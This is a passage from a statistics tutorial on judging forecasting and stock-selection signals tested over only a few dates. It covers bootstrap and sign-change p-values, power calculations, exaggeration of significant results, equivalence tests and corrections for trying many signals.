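where *L*ₜ is the date's leverage. With five equal dates, this is the average of the scores after the sign changes. The *t* statistic ranks the patterns in the same order, so the p-value is again 0.125, or 0.0625 under strict counting.

The p-value is also 0.125 in the earlier variation where the first date has 4,000 firms instead of 800, whether the analyst uses the slope or its *t* statistic. The three clustered standard errors gave p-values of 0.027, 0.049 and 0.093 for the same data. MacKinnon and colleagues explain in their guide that the wild bootstrap works well with unequal clusters because the regressors never change, so every artificial dataset has the same imbalance as the real one. If the analyst resampled dates instead, the large date would be missing from about a third of the samples and appear more than once in about a quarter.

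Cameron and colleagues popularized the method with simulations like those in the next table. Each dataset had 5 to 30 clusters of 30 individuals, with normally distributed shocks shared within each cluster. The table shows how often tests at the 5 percent level rejected a true null hypothesis in 1,000 datasets.

| Test | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 30 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
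| All cases treated as independent | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Clustered standard error, normal threshold | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Jackknife standard error, normal threshold | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Resampled clusters, bootstrap-*t* | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The wild bootstrap did equally well when the noise varied with the regressor. With five clusters, it rejected a true null hypothesis 5.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent for the clustered standard error.

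The 5.4 percent rejection rate with five clusters overstates how well the test works. The pattern with all signs positive reproduces the original data, so at least one pattern in 32, or 3.1 percent, always ties with the real statistic. Cameron and colleagues' test rejects when the real statistic is in the top or bottom 2.5 percent, so it would never reject if it used all 32 patterns and counted ties. The 5.4 percent must therefore depend on chance variation among the 399 random draws in each test and on how the program handled values that should have been equal. With ten clusters there are 1,024 patterns, which nearly eliminates this problem, so the good results there are more informative.

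Cameron and colleagues also applied the methods to a 1986 US tax reform that made health insurance cheaper for the self-employed. The clusters were years, five before the reform and three after. The estimated effect on insurance coverage was 5.5 percentage points. They tested whether it differed from 4 points, because the evidence against zero was overwhelming. The p-value was 0.043 with the normal distribution, 0.090 with a *t* distribution with six degrees of freedom, 0.070 with a wild bootstrap and 0.209 with a bootstrap that resampled years. They considered the last figure implausibly large. When a regressor takes only two values, as the reform indicator does, some resamples contain almost no variation in it, which distorts the results. A signal that varies across firms at every date avoids this problem.

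### When the clusters are alike

For years, researchers used the wild bootstrap with as few as five clusters, although its theory covered only large numbers of clusters. *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters* (Canay, Santos and Shaikh, 2021) gives a theory for a fixed number of clusters, each with a very large number of units. It distinguishes the *unstudentized* version of the test, which compares slopes, from the *studentized* version, which compares *t* statistics, as in the steps above.

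The unstudentized test rejects a true null no more often than intended if the variances and covariances of the regressors are the same in every cluster, apart from an overall scale factor. A regression with one signal and an intercept for each date always meets this condition, because the signal has a single variance in each cluster and any two variances differ only by a scale factor. The signal can therefore be twice as dispersed in one year as in another.

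Adding control variables can violate the condition. Suppose the analyst controls for firm size, and the signal tends to be higher for large firms in some years and for small firms in others. A single pooled regression then fits the relationship between signal and size poorly at every date, and changing the residuals' signs no longer reproduces the right variation. Canay, Santos and Shaikh simulated tests at the 10 percent level with five clusters. With one regressor and cluster intercepts, the unstudentized test rejected a true null 6 to 10 percent of the time. With two or three regressors whose relationship varied across clusters, it did so 14 to 18 percent of the time with cluster intercepts and 23 to 39 percent without them. The analyst can avoid the problem by running a separate regression at each date and applying the sign-change test to the five slopes. Cai and colleagues recommend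 this approach when the clusters differ, provided each cluster has enough variation to estimate the slope.

Studentizing weakens the guarantee, since the studentized test may reject a true null more often than intended, but by at most 2^(1−*q*), the same quantity as the smallest p-value. With eight clusters, the excess is at most 0.008, so a 5 percent test rejects a true null at most 5.8 percent of the time. With five clusters, the limits are 0.0625 and 11.25 percent. The actual excess can be much smaller, and was less than two percentage points in one set of simulations at the 12.5 percent level with five clusters and cluster intercepts.

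Canay, Santos and Shaikh suggest subtracting the bound from the significance level to remove any excess. At the 5 percent level, this correction is impossible with five clusters, because 0.05 − 0.0625 is negative. With six, the adjusted level is 0.019, below the smallest possible p-value of 0.031, so the test never rejects. The correction becomes usable with seven. They still see good reasons to studentize when there are more clusters, because studentizing makes the false rejection rate approach the intended rate faster as clusters are added.

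Both results assume that the true slope is the same in every cluster. Common shocks violate this assumption in a signal test because they change the slope from year to year. An analyst testing the long-run null with a single signal and date intercepts can instead use the sign-change argument, which requires only independent and symmetric shocks. That argument no longer holds exactly when a pooled regression includes control variables.

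### Six-point weights

In the running example, the p-value is 0.0625 or 0.125 depending on how the analyst counts ties. *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors* (Webb, 2014) describes such p-values as "not point identified", meaning that the data determine an interval rather than a single number. To address this, Webb proposes multiplying each cluster's residuals by one of six weights instead of two. Stata lists the weights as ±√(1/2), ±1 and ±√(3/2), or about ±0.71, ±1 and ±1.22, each with probability 1/6. Like the two-point weights, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

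With six-point weights, five dates have 6⁵, or 7,776, weight patterns. In Webb's simulations, existing bootstrap methods performed poorly with fewer than eleven clusters, and these weights made the wild bootstrap more reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend six-point weights when there are fewer than about twelve clusters.

In the running example, the *t* statistic is at least 2.53 in absolute value in 656 of the 7,776 weight patterns, so the p-value is 0.084. Only six patterns tie with the real statistic, so the rule for counting ties no longer matters. With these weights, the test can also reject at the 5 percent level with five dates. If the score for 2023 had been 0.01 instead of −0.01, the p-value would have been 0.023, whereas the sign-change test would have given its minimum of 0.0625.

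However, Canay, Santos and Shaikh's guarantee does not extend to these weights. Their proof relies on a symmetric score being as likely as its sign-flipped counterpart under the null hypothesis. A score of 0.08 may have been as likely as −0.08, but this does not imply that 0.098, the result of multiplying it by 1.22, was equally likely. With six-point weights, the artificial datasets therefore only approximate what might have happened, and the approximation depends on the sizes of the five observed scores.

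The six-point weights may still perform well even though the theorem doesn't cover them. Canay, Santos and Shaikh simulated another alternative to plus and minus one, an older set of two unequal weights. With five clusters, the unstudentized test at the 10 percent level rejected a true null 14 or 15 percent of the time, even when the clusters were alike. The studentized test with the same weights rejected only 6 or 7 percent of the time. Support for the six-point weights comes from simulations, so an analyst has to judge whether the simulated clusters resemble the dates at hand.

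### Finer p-values and more information

A method with more artificial datasets can report a more precise p-value, but every dataset still comes from the same five scores.

| Method | Possible datasets | Smallest possible p-value | P-value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled dates, percentile method | 3,125 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Sign changes, ties counted | 32 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Six-point weights, *t* statistic | 7,776 | 0.0008 | 0.084 |

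The six-point weights give very small p-values when the five scores are almost equal, while the sign-change test gives 0.0625 for any five positive scores, however much they differ. With the six-point weights, as with the *t*-test, similar scores count as evidence that the average is precise. This is reasonable if the spread of the five scores is a good guide to how much other years would vary, which it may not be after a long boom or a run of years without a crisis.

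Adding random draws is even less useful, because it only brings the p-value closer to the exact one, which an analyst with five dates can get by listing all 32 sign patterns. In the example, the exact p-value is 0.125, and p-values from 999 random patterns would vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Cai and colleagues suggest random draws only when there are more than ten clusters, since the number of patterns then exceeds 2,000.

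More clusters help if they are independent. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) studies prices on Kalshi, an exchange where traders bet on events such as the next US inflation figure. The regressions use 484 snapshots of these markets, taken between 30 days and one hour before each release, and cluster them by release. With 79 clusters, the smallest possible p-value is not a concern. Angelini reports that a wild cluster bootstrap gave more conservative results than the clustered standard errors, though the main estimates remained "statistically meaningful". But the sample has at most 46 releases of headline inflation, so the 79 clusters must count headline and core inflation separately, even though the US government publishes both for a given month in the same report. A shock to that month's prices can affect both, and a bootstrap that flips their signs separately treats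 them as independent.

The analyst with five yearly scores can get new information only from additional years. A sixth score above 0.01 would lower the sign-change p-value from 0.125 to 0.0625, and a seventh such score would lower it to 0.031. A sixth score of −0.16, like those of the crisis years above, would reduce the average from 0.04 to 0.007 and raise the p-value to 0.94.

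## How strong a signal must be to show up

An analyst who plans to wait for more years of data can calculate how many are likely to be enough. The number depends on the *standardized effect*, which is the true mean of the date-level score divided by its true standard deviation across dates. A signal whose scores have a true mean of 0.04 and a true standard deviation of 0.08 has a standardized effect of 0.5. With five dates, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect it only about 14 percent of the time.

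### Power and the noncentral t distribution

Let *δ* be the standardized effect and *n* the number of dates. If the scores are independent and normal, the *t* statistic has the same distribution as

(*Z* + *δ*·√*n*) / √(*V*/(*n* − 1))

Here *Z* is a standard normal variable and *V* is an independent sum of *n* − 1 squared standard normal variables. The quantity *δ*·√*n* is the noncentrality parameter, the number of true standard errors between the long-run mean and zero. When this parameter is zero, the formula gives Student's *t* distribution. Otherwise it gives the *noncentral t distribution*, which is shifted away from zero. This distribution is also skewed, because scores that happen to fall close together can make the ratio very large. Power is the probability that the ratio falls outside the test's thresholds.

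With five dates and an effect of 0.5, the noncentrality parameter is 1.12, far below the threshold of 2.78. For the test to reject 80 percent of the time, the parameter must be about 3.76, which requires an effect of 1.7. The table gives the effect needed for 80 percent power with other numbers of dates. The last two columns convert that effect into a mean rank correlation, using either the running example's standard deviation of 0.035 or a more typical 0.10.

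| Dates | Effect needed | Effect needed if the standard deviation were known | Mean needed, standard deviation 0.035 | Mean needed, standard deviation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

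Five dates are therefore enough to detect a mean of 0.06 if the scores are as steady as those in the running example. If the standard deviation were 0.10, the mean would have to be 0.17, well above the 0.05 to 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues call stellar. In all but one of the series they collected, the standardized effect was about one-third or less. Detecting an effect of one-third with 80 percent power requires about 73 independent periods.

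The third column shows how much of the problem comes from having to estimate the standard deviation. Ibragimov and Müller calculated the largest loss of power compared with a test that uses the true value. For groups with equal variances, it is 5.8 percentage points with 16 groups, 13 with eight and 32 with four. The same calculation gives about 24 points for five groups. An analyst with 16 independent dates therefore loses little power by using Student's *t*, and the loss is severe only with far fewer dates.

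A different test can't recover this loss without further assumptions. Ibragimov and Müller prove that, when the variances are equal, the *t*-test has the most power of any test that stays valid under unequal variances and doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Tests that also allow for correlation between dates have even less power in a very short series. The two-sided sign-change test has no power at the 5 percent level with five dates, because its p-value can't fall below 0.0625.

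Simulations agree with these calculations. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, drew 100,000 samples for each combination of sample size and effect. With five normal observations, the *t*-test detected an effect of 1 in 40 percent of samples and an effect of 2 in 91 percent. With three observations, the figures were 18 and 47 percent. With two, the test detected even an effect of 10 in only 73 percent of samples.

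De Winter concludes that a *t*-test on as few as two observations is acceptable in principle if the effect is very large. Such effects may be common in engineering, where measurements vary little, but they are rare in forecasting. The conclusion also depends on the shape of the distribution. When de Winter drew from a strongly skewed population, the one-sample test rejected a true null 15 percent of the time with three observations and 14 percent with fifteen. Its power also appeared to rise, from 18 to 33 percent for an effect of 1 with three observations, but part of that increase came from the test's tendency to reject too often.

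A power calculation needs a standard deviation from a source other than the five scores, because five scores estimate it too imprecisely. In the running example, the confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.021 to 0.102. If the true mean were 0.04, power would be about 88 percent at the lower end of that interval and 10 percent at the upper end. A longer history of the same signal, or of similar ones, gives a better estimate. Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, measured the variability of 60 stock signals in two successive periods of about eight years. Variability in the first period explained 52 percent of the differences in variability between signals in the second.

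### Return per unit of risk

Investors already have a name for something close to the standardized effect. The *information ratio* is a portfolio's average return above its benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, usually per year. Qian and Hua show that if an investor weights stocks by the signal and holds the target risk constant, the excess return in each period is approximately

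correlation × √(number of stocks) × target risk × dispersion of returns

The dispersion of risk-adjusted returns across stocks varies little over time, so most of the variation in excess return comes from the correlation between signal and return. The information ratio is therefore approximately the mean correlation divided by its standard deviation, which is the standardized effect when evaluation periods are yearly. A signal needs a yearly information ratio of about 1.7 to have an 80 percent chance of reaching significance in five years.

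Among the signals that Qian and Hua tested on US stocks from 1987 to 2003, a ranking by gross profit relative to company value had an annual information ratio of about 0.9, and a ranking by forecast earnings relative to price had one of about 0.4. If these were the true values, a test on five yearly scores would detect the first signal 34 percent of the time and the second 11 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent power would take 12 years for the first and about 50 for the second. Over the study's 67 quarters, the second signal has a *t* statistic of only about 1.6.

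### Adding units

A larger cross-section reduces only the noise from individual units. *The generalized fundamental law of active management* gives the information ratio as

*μ* / √((1 − *μ*² − *σ*²)/*N* + *σ*²)

where *μ* is the mean correlation, *N* is the number of stocks and *σ* is the standard deviation of the correlation that would remain with unlimited stocks. Only the first term under the root shrinks as *N* grows, so the ratio can't exceed *μ*/*σ*, the upper bound that Ding and Martin (2017) derived in *The fundamental law of active management*.

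For a mean of 0.03 and a *σ* of 0.1, the ratio is 0.27 with 500 stocks and 0.30 with 5,000. If each date is an independent period, a test on five dates has a power of 7.7 percent with 500 stocks and 8.2 percent with 5,000. With twenty dates and 500 stocks, the power is 21 percent.

With five dates, increasing the number of stocks from 500 to 5,000 raises power only from 35 to 40 percent, even for an exceptional signal with a mean of 0.10. Keeping 500 stocks and doubling the number of dates to ten raises it to 73 percent. Adding units is worthwhile when *N* is small enough for individual noise to dominate, as with 20 countries, but this is rarely true of stock signals.

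### Ways to raise power

An analyst who can't get more years can raise power by reducing the scores' variability or making stronger assumptions. The table starts from five dates and a standardized effect of 0.5.

| Change to the test | Power |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Monthly results instead of yearly ones | 20% |
| Common factors removed that caused half the variance of the scores | 23% |
| One-sided test | 24% |
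| Comparison with a benchmark whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the signal's | 27% |
| Average over four markets with independent shocks | 40% |

Using monthly results helps less than having twelve times as many scores might suggest. Dividing each year into twelve independent months also divides the standardized effect by √12, so the noncentrality parameter remains 1.12. The only gain is the lower threshold that 60 scores allow. The analyst has to assume that the months are independent and that the signal is equally strong throughout the year. If the signal is much stronger in the first month, a test on one-month outcomes may have more power, but it no longer tests whether the signal predicts one-year outcomes.

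Removing common factors can help more, for example by ranking firms only within their industry or by subtracting the part of each return that market movements explain. The analyst has to know each firm's exposure to those factors at the cutoff date and assume that the signal's useful information is not about them. A signal that is good at choosing industries will look worthless in a test that compares firms only within industries.

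Controlling for known factors also removes only some of the variation. Qian and Hua made their portfolios neutral to the overall market, 13 characteristics such as size, and 55 industries. The signals' correlations still varied about 1.5 times as much, on average, as noise from individual stocks would explain. Their variance was therefore about 2.25 times as large as that noise would produce, so more than half of it had some other source. The portfolios had a target risk of 5 percent a year, but their actual risk averaged 7.7 percent and reached 13.1 percent for the most variable signal.

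Comparing the signal with a benchmark removes shocks that the analyst can't name, as long as they affect both in the same way. If the two sets of date-level scores have equal standard deviations *s* and a correlation of *r*, their difference has a standard deviation of

*s*·√(2·(1 − *r*))

Subtraction therefore reduces variability only if *r* is above 0.5. In the table, the signal beats the benchmark by half a standard deviation on average, and a correlation of 0.8 raises the standardized effect from 0.5 to 0.79. De Winter found the same benefit with three pairs of observations. For a difference of two standard deviations, power passed 80 percent once the correlation within pairs exceeded 0.8. However, comparing the signal with a benchmark supports a narrower conclusion, because a signal may beat a poor benchmark and still be of no use.

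Forecasts of a single series benefit in the same way. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts to find how large the ratio of their error variances must be for significance at the 5 percent level. With ten periods and no correlation of any kind, the worse forecast's error variance had to be 3.18 times the better one's. When the two forecasts' errors had a correlation of 0.9, a ratio of 1.69 was enough. With 20 periods, the required ratios were 2.16 and 1.41.

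Ten periods are few even when the forecasts are closely matched, because a ratio of 1.69 means cutting the error variance by 41 percent. Ashley concludes that a 20 percent reduction in mean squared error typically needs more than 100 periods to be significant. An earlier paper, *Non-nested Model Selection/Validation*, found that the 5 to 20 periods researchers usually set aside were too few to credibly detect reductions of 20 to 30 percent. These figures are for one outcome per period, so they don't apply directly to a score averaged over hundreds of firms.

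A significant result can depend on a single period, as one of Ashley's examples shows. Two models of the US wheat market, which used wheat prices from different cities, forecast domestic consumption over 16 quarters. Their errors had a correlation of 0.99, and one model's mean squared error was 19 percent lower, which was significant at the 5 percent level. But both models had made an unusually large error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the improvement was 15 percent and the median p-value from Ashley's bootstrap was 0.08.

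Adding markets gives the largest gain in the table, but it relies on the strongest assumptions. The signal must be equally strong in all four markets, and their shocks must be independent. The analyst could then even treat the 20 market-years as separate scores, which would raise power to 56 percent. If shocks in every pair of markets have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over four markets gives a power of only 19 percent, and no number of such markets would raise it above about 23 percent. Interest-rate changes, oil prices and technology booms affect stock markets in different countries at the same time, so the assumption of independence is hard to defend for them. It may be easier to defend for unrelated kinds of outcome, such as crop yields and elections.

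With five dates, a one-sided test lowers the effect needed for 80 percent power from 1.7 to 1.4, but it requires committing in advance to ignore even a strongly negative average. That commitment is reasonable for a probability forecast that an analyst would use only if it beat the benchmark, but harder to justify for a stock signal that an investor could reverse.

### Significant results that are too large

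Low power also makes the significant results misleading. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two measures of this problem. The *type S error rate* is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The *exaggeration ratio*, or expected type M error, is the average absolute size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. Both depend on an assumed true effect, which should come from evidence outside the study.

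A 2007 study of 2,972 Americans found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, with a p-value of 0.015 and a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research had found that most influences on the sex ratio change it by about one point or less, and an estimate in this study had to be at least 6.5 points to be significant. Even if the true difference were one point, the study's power would have been 6 percent. A significant estimate would have had the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and been about eight times too large on average.

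The next table applies the same definitions to a two-sided *t*-test with five dates.

| Standardized effect | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 11% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 40% | Less than 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 1.7 | 80% | Almost none | 1.1 |

At an effect of 0.5, a significant average rarely has the wrong sign, but it is about twice the true mean. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.035 and a true mean of 0.018, significant averages would be around 0.037. An analyst who saw only those results would expect about twice the profit the signal could deliver.

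Significant results exaggerate the information ratio even more. With five dates, the observed average must be at least 1.24 times the observed standard deviation to be significant. A signal with a true ratio of 0.5 must therefore appear at least about 2.5 times as good as it is to produce a significant positive result. Significant samples tend to have both an unusually high average and an unusually small spread, so they overstate both the signal's strength and its reliability.

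For five dates and an effect of 0.5, Gelman and Carlin's published code gives a power of about 10 percent, a wrong-sign rate of 9 percent and an exaggeration ratio of 3.4. These figures differ from those given by the noncentral *t* distribution because the code shifts Student's *t* distribution to the true effect and treats the standard error as fixed, whereas a real *t*-test estimates the standard error from the same scores. The difference disappears with many dates, but with five an analyst should use the noncentral *t* distribution.

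Some methodologists doubt that these quantities describe the problem best. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Daniël Lakens and colleagues, recommends testing against the smallest effect that matters instead of calculating sign errors. To warn readers about exaggeration, Lakens and colleagues prefer estimates that correct for selection, or the *critical effect size*, the smallest observed effect that could have been significant. In a 2025 blog post, *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Lakens also calls the idea of a type S error conceptually incoherent. Gelman replied there that the calculations are useful wherever people select results by significance, and that researchers should analyze the design of nearly any study before running it.

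The disagreement matters little for five dates because both approaches lead to the same warning. The critical effect size is 1.24 standard deviations, which can be calculated without guessing the true effect. An analyst who believes that good signals have effects of about 0.5 can therefore see that any significant estimate will be too large. Calculating the average overestimate requires assuming a value for the true effect.

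Low power also makes a significant result weaker evidence that any effect exists. In De Winter's example, half of all tested effects are real, with a size of one standard deviation. When each test compares two groups of two observations, 65 percent of the significant findings would be real, compared with 95 percent for groups of 100. Gelman and Carlin therefore reject the common belief that a significant result is especially impressive when power is low.

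### Non-significant results and equivalence tests

A worthless signal gives a non-significant result 95 percent of the time. With five dates, a signal with a standardized effect of 0.5 does so 86 percent of the time. These rates are so close that a non-significant result hardly helps distinguish the two signals.

Calculating power from the observed scores doesn't help either. If the true mean and standard deviation were 0.04 and 0.035, as observed in the running example, another five years would give a significant result about 49 percent of the time. But this figure depends only on the number of dates and the *t* statistic of 2.53, so it provides no information beyond the p-value. Gelman and Carlin note that researchers often use such calculations to excuse non-significant findings.

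A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which values of the mean are still plausible. The running example's interval, from −0.004 to 0.084, includes zero but also values that would make the signal excellent, so the analyst can't report that the signal has no information.

To support a claim that a signal is practically useless, the analyst needs an *equivalence test*. Before seeing the scores, the analyst chooses the smallest mean that would matter, for example a mean correlation of 0.02 if an investor would need at least that much to cover trading costs. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. The null hypothesis is that the mean is 0.02 or higher in one test, and −0.02 or lower in the other. If the analyst rejects both, the mean is probably too close to zero to matter. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the mean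 lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02.

In the running example, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.006 to 0.074, so the equivalence test fails. The data do not establish the opposite claim, that the mean is above 0.02, either. The *t* statistic for that claim is (0.04 − 0.02)/0.0158, or 1.26, and the one-sided p-value is 0.14. The five years of results are compatible with both a signal too weak to trade and a very good one.

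Five dates are rarely enough to demonstrate equivalence, even for a worthless signal. If the scores had averaged zero with the same standard deviation of 0.035, the 90 percent interval would have run from −0.034 to 0.034, which is too wide to fit within equivalence limits of ±0.02. The standard deviation would have had to be below 0.021. If the true mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.035, an equivalence test with these limits needs nearly 30 dates for 80 percent power. At a standard deviation of 0.10, it needs more than 200.

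## Choosing among many signals when dates are few

The power calculations above assume that the analyst tests one signal, but many analysts test dozens and report the best. Suppose the signal in the running example, with its *t* statistic of 2.53, was the best of 20. If all 20 signals were useless and had independent, normal scores, the chance that at least one would reach a *t* statistic of 2.53 would be 48 percent. The chance would rise to 74 percent if the analyst could also reverse a signal with a strongly negative average.

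### The arithmetic of 20 signals

A useless signal has a 95 percent chance of failing a test at the 5 percent level. If 20 such signals are tested independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance that at least one useless signal passes is then at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5 percent, even if the signals are correlated. However, a signal needs a much larger test statistic to pass, especially with few dates.

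| Signals tested | Chance of a false rejection without correction | Corrected *t* threshold, five dates | Corrected threshold, long sample | Dates needed for the sign-change test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.78 | 1.96 | 6 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.60 | 2.58 | 8 |
| 20 | 64% | 6.8 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 99% | 10.3 | 3.5 | 12 |

In a long sample, correcting for 20 signals raises the threshold by about half. With five dates, the same correction more than doubles it, because Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom has fat tails. The signal in the running example would need a mean rank correlation of about 0.107 instead of 0.04, which is higher than that of the models Zhang and colleagues call stellar. The two-sided sign-change test can't pass until there are ten dates, when its smallest possible p-value falls to 0.002.

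### White's Reality Check

The Bonferroni correction ignores how the signals are related. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a bootstrap that takes this into account. The null hypothesis is that even the best signal is no better than a benchmark in the long run. The test has four steps:

1. Compute each signal's average score relative to the benchmark, and record the largest average.
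2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive dates with replacement, using the same draw for every signal.
3. Compute each signal's average in the artificial history, subtract its real average, and record the largest difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of these largest differences that exceed the largest real average.

Subtracting the real averages makes every signal as good as the benchmark, on average, in the artificial histories. Because all signals share the same draw, two signals that succeed and fail together in the real data also do so in the bootstrap, so including the second raises the threshold only slightly.

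White applied the test to 3,654 models that forecast daily returns on the S&P 500 from combinations of three technical indicators. The best model had a smaller squared error than a constant forecast over 758 trading days. Its p-value was 0.107 when it was treated as the only model tried, and 0.367 after allowing for the search.

The method relies on a long series. White's proof assumes that the number of periods grows without limit, and that the blocks get longer while each becomes a smaller fraction of the series. Five dates are too few for blocks that are both long and numerous.

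Even with blocks of a single date, the test fails in the running example. For one signal and a benchmark of zero, an artificial average must reach 0.08 to exceed the real average by 0.04. Only one of the 3,125 possible draws reaches it, by picking the 0.08 all five times. The p-value is therefore about 0.0003, compared with 0.032 for the one-sided *t*-test. Because the test understates the p-value this much for one signal, it can't be trusted to correct for choosing among 20.

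White also asked whether continued searching might keep a truly good model from being detected, since adding a model that isn't the new best can only raise the p-value. White answered that the p-value of a truly best model still falls toward zero as the series grows, but this doesn't help an analyst with only five dates. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains that Peter Hansen's 2005 version, the Superior Predictive Ability test, gains power by re-centering the null distribution. It also needs a long series.

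### Signals that share the same shocks

Signals tested on the same dates are rarely independent. If all 20 signals favor technology firms, a technology boom raises all their scores. The chance of at least one false rejection is then lower than the 64 percent for independent signals, but false rejections tend to occur together, so 15 significant signals may be no more convincing than one.

The number of distinct bets can be far smaller than the number of signals. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied language models that invent and test trading strategies. A hundred strategies from one search amounted to six to eight independent series of returns. Correcting for seven signals instead of a hundred would lower the threshold for five dates from 10.3 to 5.1.

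An analyst can't estimate the effective number of independent signals from five scores per signal. Once each signal's average is subtracted, its five scores can vary in at most four independent ways, so even 20 unrelated signals would look like four or fewer. The estimate has to come from more frequent data, such as the monthly returns of portfolios built on each signal.

The sign-change test accounts for the dependence among signals without estimating it. The analyst draws one sign per date, applies it to *all* the signals' scores at that date, and records the largest absolute *t* statistic across the signals. The p-value is the share of sign patterns in which this maximum is at least as large as in the real data. Statisticians call this kind of procedure maxT. If the 20 signals are near-copies, the maximum is hardly larger than it would be for one signal, so the correction barely raises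 the p-value.

*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) uses data on five car models to show that maxT can work on tiny samples. It tests for links between fuel economy and ten other variables by shuffling the fuel figures, which have 120 possible orders. At the 10 percent level, maxT finds two links, while Bonferroni finds none because it multiplies the smallest p-value, 1/60, by ten to get 1/6.

Sign changes give fewer possible arrangements. The joint test needs at least six dates to be able to reject at the 5 percent level, however many signals there are, while the Bonferroni version needs ten dates for 20 signals.

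That advantage is smaller than it looks if the signals are independent. With six dates, the test rejects only if no other sign pattern gives a maximum *t* statistic as large as the real one. For every useless signal, some pattern makes all six scores positive. With 19 useless signals and normal scores, the largest of these *t* statistics exceeds 6.7 half the time, so a real signal often must exceed that too. The ordinary *t*-test with a Bonferroni correction requires only 5.6.

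The joint test also requires the whole set of scores at a date to be as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. This is a stronger condition than the one in *More Power by using Fewer Permutations* (2023), which states symmetry about zero for each variable. A rare crash that hurts all the signals at once violates the stronger condition.

### The minimum backtest length

A backtest is a simulation of how a strategy would have performed in the past. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how long a backtest must be, given the number of strategies tried, using the annual Sharpe ratio to measure performance. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero and its returns are independent and normal, the ratio estimated from *y* years of data is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√*y*.

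The best of *N* such estimates will be well above zero. For *N* independent standard normal variables, the expected maximum is approximately

*E* = (1 − *γ*)·*Φ*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ*·*Φ*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*·*e*))

Here *Φ*⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, *e* is about 2.718 and *γ* is about 0.577. The best of *N* useless strategies therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of *E*/√*y*. Setting this equal to a target ratio *S* and solving for *y* gives the minimum backtest length:

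*y* = (*E*/*S*)², which is less than 2·ln(*N*)/*S*²

For ten strategies *E* is 1.57, so if all ten are useless, the best should still show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 after one year. With five years of data, the expected maximum reaches 1 at 45 useless strategies, but the best of 45 exceeds 1 in only about 44 percent of searches. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that trying more than 45 makes a spurious ratio of 1 almost guaranteed.

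The formula assumes independent trials. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the limit conservative for related strategies, and they suggest estimating the number of independent trials. They also describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient.

The formula is too lenient for a signal with only yearly scores. It assumes the standard deviation of returns is well measured, which is reasonable with five years of daily returns but not with only five scores. The best of 20 useless strategies has a median ratio of about 0.8 after five years if the standard deviation is known. If the analyst estimates it from five yearly scores, the median is 1.1, close to the 1.13 in the running example.

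A search can also artificially lower a threshold of this kind. Gençay required each new strategy to beat *E* multiplied by the spread of all the Sharpe ratios tried so far. Adding a mediocre near-copy of an earlier strategy raises *E* slightly but reduces the spread by more, so the threshold falls. Gençay therefore set a minimum spread in advance and tested a version in which the threshold could never fall.

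### What happened to strategies after launch

In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) compared backtests with later results for 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions sold to professional investors between 2009 and 2025. Liu rescaled all returns to a volatility of 10 percent a year. The strategies' average annual return fell from 3.6 percent in simulation over the six months before launch to 1.5 percent in live results over the six months after. Over twelve-month windows, the average fell from 4.1 to 1.0 percent.

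Backtested returns were a weak predictor of which strategy would do best. An extra percentage point of backtested return was associated with only 0.14 points of extra live return over twelve months, and with 0.03 points when Liu measured live returns relative to similar strategies.

Searching through many rules is only one possible cause. Liu attributes most of the backtests' apparent information to market conditions before launch. Strategies launched after the weakest conditions for their type improved by about 0.8 points, while those launched after the strongest conditions lost roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points. An institution that launches a strategy after a good run has, in effect, selected the evaluation period. Liu could not observe strategies that institutions rejected, so the number of trials before each launch is unknown.

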